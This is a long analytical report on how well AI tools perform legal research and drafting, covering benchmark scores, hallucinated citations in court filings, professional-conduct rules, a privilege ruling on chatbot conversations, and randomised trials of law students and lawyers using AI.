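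Half of the score was for accuracy, meaning a correct and complete answer. Another 40% was for authoritativeness, which required relevant and valid sources, and 10% was for appropriateness, meaning an answer clear enough to send to a colleague or client. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, according to LawNext, the legal products scored 79% to 81%, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%. The legal products scored 76% on authoritativeness and ChatGPT 70%, so access to a legal database seems to have improved the sources more than the answers.

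Vals AI suggests that lawyers lose points because they tend to write briefly for busy readers, while graders compare their answers with a fuller reference. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations, the lawyers gave a short answer that left out the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products listed the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. But brevity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the products scored higher on three quarters of the questions, and by an average of 31 points on those questions. The lawyers did have fewer zero scores than the products, and they scored 100% on a question about the sale of securities through an unlicensed broker, which some of the products took to be about real estate.

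Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted on the day of publication that the market leaders, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part. vLex, another large research company, withdrew before the results came out. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores are probably higher than they would be for the market as a whole. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

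### Legal Research Bench

A test that awards partial credit can give a high score to an answer with a serious gap. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from Vals AI, gives no partial credit in its main score. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed its 413 questions about American law, spending about four hours on each. Every question has a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance that covers only what a correct answer must include. The average rubric has 9.4 criteria, each worth one to three points. At least one three-point criterion covers the central legal conclusion.

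The main result is the all-pass rate, the share of answers that meet every criterion in their rubric. An answer must also pass a source check, which it fails if any cited link is invalid or leads to something other than the authority named. The researchers tested 13 models, all released between February and June 2026, as agents. Each had up to three hours per question and could search the web and CourtListener (a free database of court decisions), read the documents it found, and go back to them for particular passages.

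One of the published sample questions concerns a Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight. It chose two trailers from a manufacturer and leased them from a finance company that bought them for this purpose. The refrigeration failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the haulage company stopped paying. It must keep paying, because under Virginia law a business that leases equipment through a financier owes the rent once it has accepted the goods, even if they break. The financier isn't responsible for the defects. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, cited eight authorities, all valid, but failed because it missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, met all 12 after 174 tool calls but also failed, because it cited nothing.

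Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest all-pass rate of the 13, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is small enough that it could be due to chance. The table shows some of the results from Drozdov and colleagues.

| Model | All-pass rate with tools | Share of rubric points with tools | All-pass rate without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
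| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 83.2% | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 75.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

The last column is the strongest evidence in these studies for giving a model access to the law. Every model with tools had a higher all-pass rate than any model without them. Asking a chatbot a legal question with web search turned off is much closer to the conditions in the last column than to those in the first. However, searching more did not make an agent better. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and Claude Opus 4.8 only 29.

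Every model did worse on questions that required it to combine or reconcile several sources, such as decisions from courts that disagree. The average all-pass rate was 20.4% on these questions and 29.9% on the others. The gap shrinks but remains after adjusting for rubric length and the number of sources needed. Scores on questions about whether a rule was still good law were close to average, which suggests that outdated law may be less of a special weakness for these agents than it was for the products of 2024. Results also varied by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law, where many people have no lawyer.

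Newer models do better. Vals AI's public leaderboard, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), scores models on 208 of the 413 questions. On 5 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 55.77%, 12 points above Claude Opus 4.8's earlier best of 43.75% on the same questions. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 Max tied for second with 55.29%, one question behind. A company's newer model is not always better, though. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%, slightly below GPT-5.5. Price is also a poor guide to performance. Of the models tied for second, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06 per question and Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

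Preparing legal work from a client's files appears even harder. By 19 November, the best model had passed 27.08% of the tasks in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which tests agents on work with documents, spreadsheets and presentations.

### Why the failures cluster

It may seem odd that a model can earn 85.4% of the points and still get fewer than half of the answers fully right. In fact 42.9% is higher than one might expect. Suppose that Claude Opus 4.8 met each criterion with a probability of 85.4%, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all 9.4 criteria in an average rubric would then be

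0.854^9.4 ≈ 0.23

So about 23% of its answers would be perfect, roughly half the observed rate. This estimate is rough because it treats the share of points as a share of criteria and assumes all rubrics are the same length. Real rubrics have between 1 and 31 criteria, and the short ones are much easier to pass. If half the questions had 5 criteria and half had 14, the expected rate would be about 28%. That is still far below the observed rate, and the most likely explanation is that the failures cluster, with many answers complete and others wrong in several places. On average, an answer that failed lost about a quarter of its points.

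Because the errors cluster, many drafts need no repair and some need a lot, but the writing may look equally polished in both, so a lawyer may not be able to tell them apart by style. A draft that answers a question with many parts deserves more suspicion than one that answers a simple question. Across all 13 models, the all-pass rate was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on those with 13 or more.

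Models tend to fail on the same questions, so asking a second one helps less than one might hope. At least one of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 was fully right on about 52% of the questions, compared with the roughly 66% expected if their failures were unrelated. When the two disagree, someone still has to work out which, if either, is right.

### Is all-pass too strict for a draft?

A draft that omits a statute can still be a better start than a blank page for a lawyer who plans to revise it, since adding the statute may take only a few minutes. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that the debate over hallucinations had neglected how much harm an error does and how useful an answer can be despite one. Thomson Reuters had already argued that lawyers can usually spot inaccurate answers quickly by opening the references and checking whether the cases are still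 good law.

That argument works better for visible errors than for omissions. Suppose a draft for the tenant explains the 30-day deadline correctly but leaves out a recent decision that text messages do not count as writing. Checking the draft's sources would reveal no error, and the lawyer would find the omission only by repeating part of the research. Vals AI uses the all-pass rate for this reason, arguing that a partly correct legal answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it seems sound. The failures were often serious, with about 41% missing at least one three-point criterion.

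The test may also be too lenient. The rubrics list what an answer must contain, so a false statement on a side issue might not lower the score. The source check, as Drozdov and colleagues describe it, confirms that a link leads to the named authority but not that the authority supports the sentence citing it. An answer could therefore pass with a misgrounded citation that Magesh and colleagues would have counted as a hallucination. The risk grows with length, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320 words, compared with 536 for the lawyers' reference answers. A rubric also cannot show which of two complete answers is better argued, so other studies ask readers to compare answers in pairs.

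The all-pass rate is the better measure for someone who will rely on an answer without checking it, such as a tenant with no lawyer. For a lawyer who will revise the draft, the most useful figure would be the time needed to make the draft good enough, which none of these tests measured. The 2025 study came closest, by deducting a point from answers whose presentation needed at least 15 minutes of correction.

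The larger gap is that no lawyers took Legal Research Bench under the same conditions as the agents. The lawyers' 69% from 2025 does not show that lawyers are still ahead of the 42.9% or 55.77%, because it includes partial credit and comes from different questions. The short answers that lost the lawyers points in 2025 would often have failed outright under an all-pass rule. Lawyers also do not fully agree on what counts as a pass. When three lawyers graded 45 of the models' answers to check the automated grading, their individual verdicts matched the majority's on only about 88% of the answers. A lawyer with an afternoon and a Westlaw subscription might score well above or well below 56% on these questions, and nobody has published a test that would show which.

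## The duty to check a draft and what checking costs

Even the best agents fail on more than four in ten questions in Legal Research Bench, so a lawyer who uses one has to check what it writes, as professional rules already require. How much work checking takes depends on how many errors the draft contains and how hard they are to find. If checking takes too much work, the lawyer might as well have written the draft herself.

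### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association writes model rules of professional conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory and mostly explains how lawyers' existing duties under those rules apply to generative AI.

The duty of competence requires a lawyer to reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" or consult someone who does. How much she must check the output depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer uses a model to summarise many long contracts. If she has already checked its summaries of a smaller batch against the contracts and found them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the rest.

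Confidentiality covers everything a lawyer learns from representing a client. Some AI tools are trained on what users type, so one client's facts could appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering such facts into one of these tools, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

A lawyer's duty of candour forbids her to make false statements of law or fact to a court. She must therefore review a model's citations and analysis before filing and correct any errors. The committee says these errors include failing to mention controlling authority.

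Supervision requires a firm's managers to set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff follow them, but a policy alone may achieve little. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a firm's written policy required independent checks of AI output and one of its lawyers filed hallucinations anyway. Williams faults the policy for not specifying how much checking the tool and the task needed, though the lawyer may have ignored it.

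A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for the time she spends. If it takes her 15 minutes to give a model the facts for a court filing, she may bill those 15 minutes and the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not the hours she would have spent writing it herself.

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that the competence standard requires evidence that nobody has. A lawyer who has tested a tool on short documents learns little about how it handles long ones, and the model behind the product may change while the name stays the same. Published tests measure how often particular tools fail, but not how often reviewers catch the failures.

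### Rules since 2024

Courts and bars have begun to turn this advice into rules. New York's courts adopted Part 161 in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. Its model rule, which individual judges may adopt, requires anyone who files AI-assisted papers, with or without a lawyer, to "carefully review" them and "independently ensure" that they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, the filer certifies that the review took place. Williams reports that the same court system considers general-purpose chatbots unsuitable for legal research and writing by its own judges and staff.

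According to Demir, California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations, and its state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Demir also lists Texas, where the Supreme Court gave preliminary approval in June 2026 to a rule under which whoever signs a filing would also vouch for its quotations and holdings. Including holdings is important because 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in mid-October 2026 involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

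### Chats with a public model after *Heppner*

A criminal case in New York tested whether conversations with a chatbot are confidential. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to, though he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. The government asked the court to rule that it could read them, and Rakoff (2026) did so in *United States v. Heppner*.

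Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat Heppner's claim of privilege. The chats also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train its models on what users typed and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner couldn't make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had given up the privilege in that information.

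The separate work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. It did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff left open what would happen if a lawyer told a client to use Claude, since the program might arguably count as the lawyer's agent, as an outside expert can.

The ruling is narrower than some early commentary suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says it does not mean that every use of generative AI in a legal matter automatically waives privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that courts may treat business products with confidentiality guarantees differently, and lists *Warner v. Gilbarco* as a ruling that protected AI-assisted work product.

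The law is unsettled for people without lawyers. The tenant in the deposit dispute has no lawyer, so attorney-client privilege cannot help her. Work-product protection might, because the federal rule for civil cases covers material that a party or her lawyer prepares for trial. *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier ruling in Rakoff's district, held that this protection does not depend on a lawyer directing the work, but Rakoff disagreed. Williams reports that at least one New York court has given a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation. Until higher courts settle the point, the tenant would be wise to assume that her landlord's lawyer may read what she typed.

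### How many false citations to expect

The comparison of ChatGPT generations that Demir cites comes from *Who Checks the Citations?*, a June 2026 Princeton study by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. The researchers gave eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, 92 prompts to draft documents like those in which courts had found hallucinations. Each model had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. They did not check whether the real cases supported the text, so their rates of false citations are minimums.

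About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

Even the lowest of these rates adds up over a whole document. If each citation has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a draft with 15 citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^15

If 6.57% of citations are false, a draft has a 64% chance of containing at least one false citation. At 1.23%, the chance is 17%. Errors may well cluster in practice, as they do in research answers. Fewer drafts would then contain a false citation, but the average for GPT-5.1 would still be about one per draft.

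Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had more than 500 later citations, while the median for the GPT-4o models was as low as 105. A less famous case may fit the client's facts better, but it is harder to check. Although models are most reliable on landmark cases, the shift to less famous ones cannot fully explain the rise in false citations, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and still had the lowest error rate. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the study did not test its successors.

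### Five kinds of citation error, and whether a model can find them

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds. The tenant's draft relies on the appeals court's decision about email. The table shows how each kind of error might appear in that draft and how often a GPT-5 agent found errors of that kind.

| Kind of error | In the tenant's draft | Share found by GPT-5 |
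|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A decision that no court ever issued | Over 80% |
| Case name mismatch | The name of the email decision with the volume and page of another case | Over 80% |
| Incorrect pincite | The right decision, but a page about something else | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | "Retain" in a quotation where the court wrote "keep" | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | A claim that the decision covered text messages | 83.2% |

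To check a pincite, a quotation or a holding, a person has to open the decision itself.

To measure how well models do this work, the researchers took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs. The briefs all predate 2022, so a language model is unlikely to have written any of them. The researchers planted errors in half the excerpts, then added 300 statements by language models about what a case had held, only 42 of which were right. They scored the models on 390 of these 1,300 items.

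The GPT-5 agent could search CourtListener and the web and take up to 30 steps per excerpt. Its recall, the share of the errors that it found, was 84.4%, compared with 58.2% without tools. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, was only 40.8%, so about 59% of its warnings were false alarms. The F1 score combines the two measures and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) ≈ 55.0%

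For every 100 errors, a lawyer using the GPT-5 agent would learn of 84, miss 16 and look into roughly 120 false alarms. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the warnings in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test did. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running Claude Opus 4.8, had the best F1 score, 68.8%. Its precision was much higher, at 76.1%, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. GPT-5 might still be the better checker for a court filing, since a missed error can harm a lawyer far more than a wasted search.

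Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. CourtListener had no record of 132 of the sound citations in the test. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which makes pincites hard to check without a subscription to Westlaw or Lexis. A Canadian tribunal could reasonably describe checking whether a case exists as "a simple search" because Canada has a free national database, CanLII, but a tenant in the United States has no equivalent.

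But missing page numbers do not fully explain the poor results on pincites. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a legal passage and the text of the cited page, so they did not have to search for it. They caught 93% to 100% of the citations in which Verma had substituted an unrelated case. When the case was right and only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to approve a page because it was on the right topic, even when it did not support the sentence. Some of the misses may be excusable, because three legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. But a checker that goes by topic is also likely to approve the claim that the email decision covered text messages.

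Verma found the same trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but flagged 35% of the sound citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest and flagged 4%.

In Demir's experiment, six text-writing models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the passages where none of the holdings offered was right. As a possible remedy, Demir also tested four "decision models", which write no text and instead return a probability for each option, including "none of these". The most cautious of them, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the passages with no right holding. However, it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages that did have one, whereas every text-writing model did so in fewer than 8%.

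The two kinds of model worked better together. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the text-writing models, only when a decision model called pplx-decider agreed with it. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of passages to 9.4% and barely changed the share of right answers. But it also raised the share of passages sent unnecessarily to a human reviewer from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of all passages to a person. Demir also trained a small model to behave much like Jev. It can run on a firm's own computers, so a firm could do such checks without sending client material to an outside company.

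### Does checking cancel the time saved?

No program yet checks drafts reliably, so a careful lawyer still has to do most of the checking. Magesh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that lawyers can either verify every proposition and citation by hand, and lose much of the promised efficiency, or rely on tools whose risks they do not know.

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) turns this into a general argument about AI in legal practice. Xira quotes its definition of a model's value to a lawyer as the time and money the model saves minus the cost of checking its output by hand. A lawyer's duty not to mislead the court stays the same however much a model saves on drafting, so Yuvaraj expects the need for checking to grow with those savings and often to cancel most of them. Above the Law quotes the paper's conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" the value of AI to lawyers.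 Yuvaraj presents the idea only as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

In this example, which uses invented hours, a lawyer needs a brief with 15 citations. By hand, she spends 6 hours finding and reading cases, 3 hours writing and 1 hour checking the finished text, for a total of 10 hours. With a model, she spends half an hour on instructions, an hour and a half on revision, 5 hours reading the 15 cases at 20 minutes each, and 2 hours looking for authorities that the model missed. The total is 9 hours, so she saves one hour. Under Opinion 512, a client who pays by the hour saves that hour's fee.

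If the lawyer confirms only that each case exists, at two minutes a case, and does not look for others, the total time falls to two and a half hours. This saves much more time, but mostly because she does not read the cases, which is how lawyers end up citing a decision for the opposite of what it held.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply on the legal website Slaw, denies that there is any paradox. It argues that lawyers already check the work of juniors, experts and partners, and that revising a decent draft takes less time than starting from a blank page. It adds that human drafts also contain errors, because lawyers rely on summaries instead of full judgments and reuse old arguments with the citations still in them. The Princeton study gives this last point some support, since its agents found more than ten citation typos that human authors had made in the older briefs.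 The reply also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes.

The first of these points is sound, as the example shows. The 5 hours of reading largely replace the 6 hours that the lawyer would have spent on research, so it is misleading to count them all as time added by using AI. She can hope to save most of the writing time. But using a model also creates new work. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice pointed out in a comment below the article that it can take a long time to establish that an invented case does not exist, whereas a textbook or citation index leads to real cases. The commenter added that someone must also look for what the model left out.

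The balance therefore depends on the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) suggests that checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a great deal for core legal work. A lawyer can quickly check a letter that restates facts she already knows, but to check a brief on unfamiliar law she must first learn the law. When checking takes a lot of effort, Williams notes, a lawyer can decline the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only for the parts she can verify. She can also check everything anyway, or check what she can and accept the risk on the rest.

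Automatic checkers could reduce the time spent checking if lawyers could rely on them to select which cases to read. In Verma's test on briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 83% of the citations to a wrong page and flagged 12% of the sound ones. In a draft with 15 citations, one of them to the wrong page, it would raise fewer than two false alarms on average. A lawyer who read only the flagged cases would spend less than an hour on them instead of 5 hours, but she would file the error about one time in six. The checker also would not detect missing authorities. Demir points out that courts expect lawyers to read every authority they cite, whatever its source. For now, a checker is more useful as a second look after that reading than as a replacement for it.

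Yuvaraj and the reply in Slaw disagree about a quantity that neither measured. Randomised trials with law students have measured part of it, the time drafting takes with and without a model.

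## Randomised trials of law students drafting with AI

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without a model. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a large gap in their times or grades is probably due to the model.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report the first randomised trial of LLM help with legal analysis. In summer 2023, 59 students at the University of Minnesota watched about two hours of training videos and then each completed four tasks at home. They wrote a complaint for a federal lawsuit, a two-page contract between a homeowner and a house painter, a page of an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk, and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergen warning. One group used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other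 used it for the handbook and the memo.

The professors graded the work on a four-point scale, one professor per task, without knowing which students had used GPT-4. The students timed themselves and received a flat fee, so they had no reason to prolong the work. They were told to stop once they would feel comfortable giving the draft to a supervising lawyer.

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with | Time saved |
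|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 12% |

GPT-4 saved the students time on all four tasks, about 97 minutes out of 512 in total. The quality of their work barely changed, and only the contract task showed a statistically significant gain, equal to about two thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. Before seeing any grades, the students ranked the tasks by how useful GPT-4 had been, and their ranking matched the order of the measured gains.

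These figures are out of date, since GPT-4 is more than three years old. They also leave out the time a supervisor would spend checking the draft, because timing stopped when it was ready for the supervisor.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the weakest students gained most on the two tasks where GPT-4 helped. They base this on how well a student's grade on one task predicted the grade on another. Among students who wrote the complaint unaided, each extra grade point on another task was associated with a complaint grade 0.66 of a point higher. Among those who used GPT-4, the difference was only 0.16 of a point, which suggests that the model narrowed the gap between weak and strong students.

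This comparison is flawed because the predictions for the two groups relied on grades from different tasks. The unaided students' other grade was for the contract. The GPT-4 users' other grades were for the handbook and the memo, which were poor predictors even of each other. Some of the apparent levelling may therefore come from the choice of tasks. But other results support the conclusion. Contract grades were less spread out with GPT-4, and *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an earlier experiment with law exams, found large gains at the bottom of the class and losses at the top.

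### Vincent AI and o1-preview in 2024

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools with 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan. One was o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The other was Vincent AI, a vLex retrieval product that is built on GPT-4o and supplies ready-made prompts for common legal tasks. The six tasks included a client email, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint, a persuasive letter and a non-disclosure agreement.

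The trial's entry in a public registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), describes how three groups of students rotated between tools. Group A did the first task without AI, the second with Vincent and the third with o1-preview, then repeated the cycle. Groups B and C started at different points in the cycle. Each student therefore did two tasks under each condition, and each task had students working under all three, so an easy task or a good student could not favour one tool across the whole trial.

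Law professors used detailed rubrics to score each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Overall quality was the average of the five scores. The researchers registered the trial more than six weeks after the students had finished, so registration is weak protection against choosing measures to suit the results.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the detailed figures from the first draft of the paper. The comparison with unaided students in the last row comes from Needham's *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (2025).

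| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality (four of six tasks) | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% | – |
| Time saved (five of six tasks) | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% | – |
| Hallucinations in total | 3 | 11 | About as many as with Vincent |

If every student finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so o1-preview's users handed in about one hallucination for every 23 pieces. J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, told Needham that lawyers are generally no worse off using AI. That is a fair summary of the average grades, but it may not hold for a lawyer who files a paper containing an invented case and has to explain it.

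Both tools mainly made the work clearer, better organised and more professional. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear gain came with o1-preview on a task that limited students to one document, the complaint they had to analyse. Accuracy made up only a fifth of the overall score, so a draft could get a much better grade without being more accurate.

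Schwarcz said in a podcast interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, that stronger students benefited this time as well. However, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the gains in speed from using Vincent were greatest for less skilled students.

### What the productivity figures mean

The researchers computed productivity by dividing overall quality by minutes spent. The draft of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported productivity gains of 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The published version replaces these figures with gains of 50% to 130% for the two tools together, in five of the six tasks.

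A gain of 130% sounds as if a lawyer could do more than twice the work, but the savings in time were much smaller than that. Even if o1-preview's best result for quality and its best result for time in the draft had come from the same task, average quality divided by average time would have risen by only

1.28 / 0.72 − 1 ≈ 78%

The higher figures probably arise because the researchers calculated each student's productivity and then averaged the results, which gives a few very fast students a lot of weight. Suppose two students each take 60 minutes to write a letter that scores 6, a productivity of 0.1 points per minute. With a model, both letters still score 6, but one student takes 15 minutes and the other 75. Average time falls by 25%, yet average productivity rises from 0.1 to 0.24, a gain of 140%.

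The measure can also rank worse work higher, since a letter that scores 2 after 25 minutes counts as more productive than one that scores 4 after an hour. The reductions in time, which were never above 37% in the draft, are a better guide to how many hours a model would save a firm.

### Why a letter gained more than a contract

Productivity rose most on complex tasks such as the persuasive letter and the analysis of the complaint. Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, the only task that involved a deal rather than a dispute.

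The most likely reason is that the documents differ in how much the writer has to decide. The writer of a persuasive letter has to choose the arguments, order them and strike the right tone, and a model can help with all of that. An NDA is mostly clauses that lawyers have reused for decades. Two competent versions look much alike, so a better draft earns few extra points. In the deposit dispute, a model could probably help more with the tenant's letter to her landlord than it could have with her lease.

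The 2023 results do not fit this explanation well, because GPT-4 improved the house painter's contract most and the client memo not at all. Differences between the models may explain part of the reversal. GPT-4 could turn a list of agreed terms into plain English, but it may have been too weak at analysis to improve a memo based on four court decisions. A reasoning model can help more with that analysis. The NDA may also have shown no gain because only about 42 students did each task under each condition, too few to reliably detect a gain as small as the one on the painter's contract. One NDA is too little evidence to conclude that models don't help with contracts.

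### From students to practising lawyers

The students in both trials had no clients and no law licences at risk. Schwarcz considers them good stand-ins for lawyers in their first or second year of practice, and says he has not tested experienced lawyers because paying 100 of them for three hours is too expensive. The tasks may differ from legal practice more than the students differ from lawyers. In the 2023 trial, only the handbook page required legal research, so the students mostly skipped the stage at which models invent cases. Lou and Shin's criticism of tests that supply preselected facts also applies here.

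However, the trials probably understate how much current models would raise quality, because GPT-4 and o1-preview are far behind the models now on sale. It is less clear that newer models would save a careful lawyer much more time, because reading the cited cases still takes just as long.

In a trial released in autumn 2026, David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers followed 133 practising patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Some had an AI drafting assistant and the others did not. Independent attorneys scored the drafts without knowing who had used the assistant. Drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90. A gain of 0.38 would move a lawyer from the middle of the unaided group to above about 65% of it.

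This is a moderate improvement, and it lasted, so the tool's novelty does not explain it. But only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the trial. If those who got little out of the assistant were more likely to leave, the true gain is smaller. Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026).

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) also tested AI help, this time with checking documents. In the trial, 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which a company had asked the court to rule in its favour because the defendant never responded. They decided whether each file met seven legal requirements, such as proof of who now owned the debt. One group had a tool based on GPT-4.1 that recommended an answer and quoted the relevant passage from the file.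 These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than the unaided group. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

The tool helped most when a fact was hard to find in a long file but easy to confirm once found. Checking a quotation in a brief is this kind of task, but judging whether a holding supports an argument is not.

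### Does drafting with a model erode the skill to judge it?

In *The training crisis*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins warn that AI targets the work that has historically trained junior lawyers. If they are right, a firm could get better drafts for years while fewer and fewer people can spot a bad one.

Supporters of AI can reply that weaker lawyers seem to write better drafts when they use a model, but that does not mean that the lawyers have learned anything. To find out, researchers have to test the lawyers without the model.

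Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, ran a trial with about 100 students in autumn 2025. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the stages. The students had 75 minutes to write a memo that worked out a legal rule from five sources. The rule concerned an obscure subject, restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it. Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this memo. All the students then worked without AI. They answered six multiple-choice questions without their notes and wrote a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation.

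According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students who used Gemini wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better than the other students'. Their second memos were also better, and they did no worse on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had predicted that these students would do worse once they could no longer use Gemini.

Schwarcz thinks Gemini helped the students understand the rule, and points out that their advantage on the second memo disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first. A simpler possibility is that those who had used Gemini were working from better notes, since the students could consult their first memo while writing the second. That would also make the advantage disappear after the adjustment. The multiple-choice test better measures what the students knew, and it showed only that AI did no harm. Good notes are valuable in practice, but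 they do not help a lawyer recognise when a model has got the law wrong.

At the end, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students let the model blur wording they had chosen carefully, which is plausible and would be a reason not to use AI for last-minute polishing. But no group revised without AI, and some of the pattern would probably have appeared anyway, because a memo that earns an unusually high grade has usually had some luck with its grader and tends to score lower when graded again.

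The patent trial offers the best evidence so far, because it involved working lawyers and a longer period of use. After 90 days, all participants reviewed and marked up a patent draft without AI. Experienced lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience showed no average gain, even though their AI-assisted drafts had improved more than their seniors' had. This weakens the argument that AI helps the weakest lawyers most.

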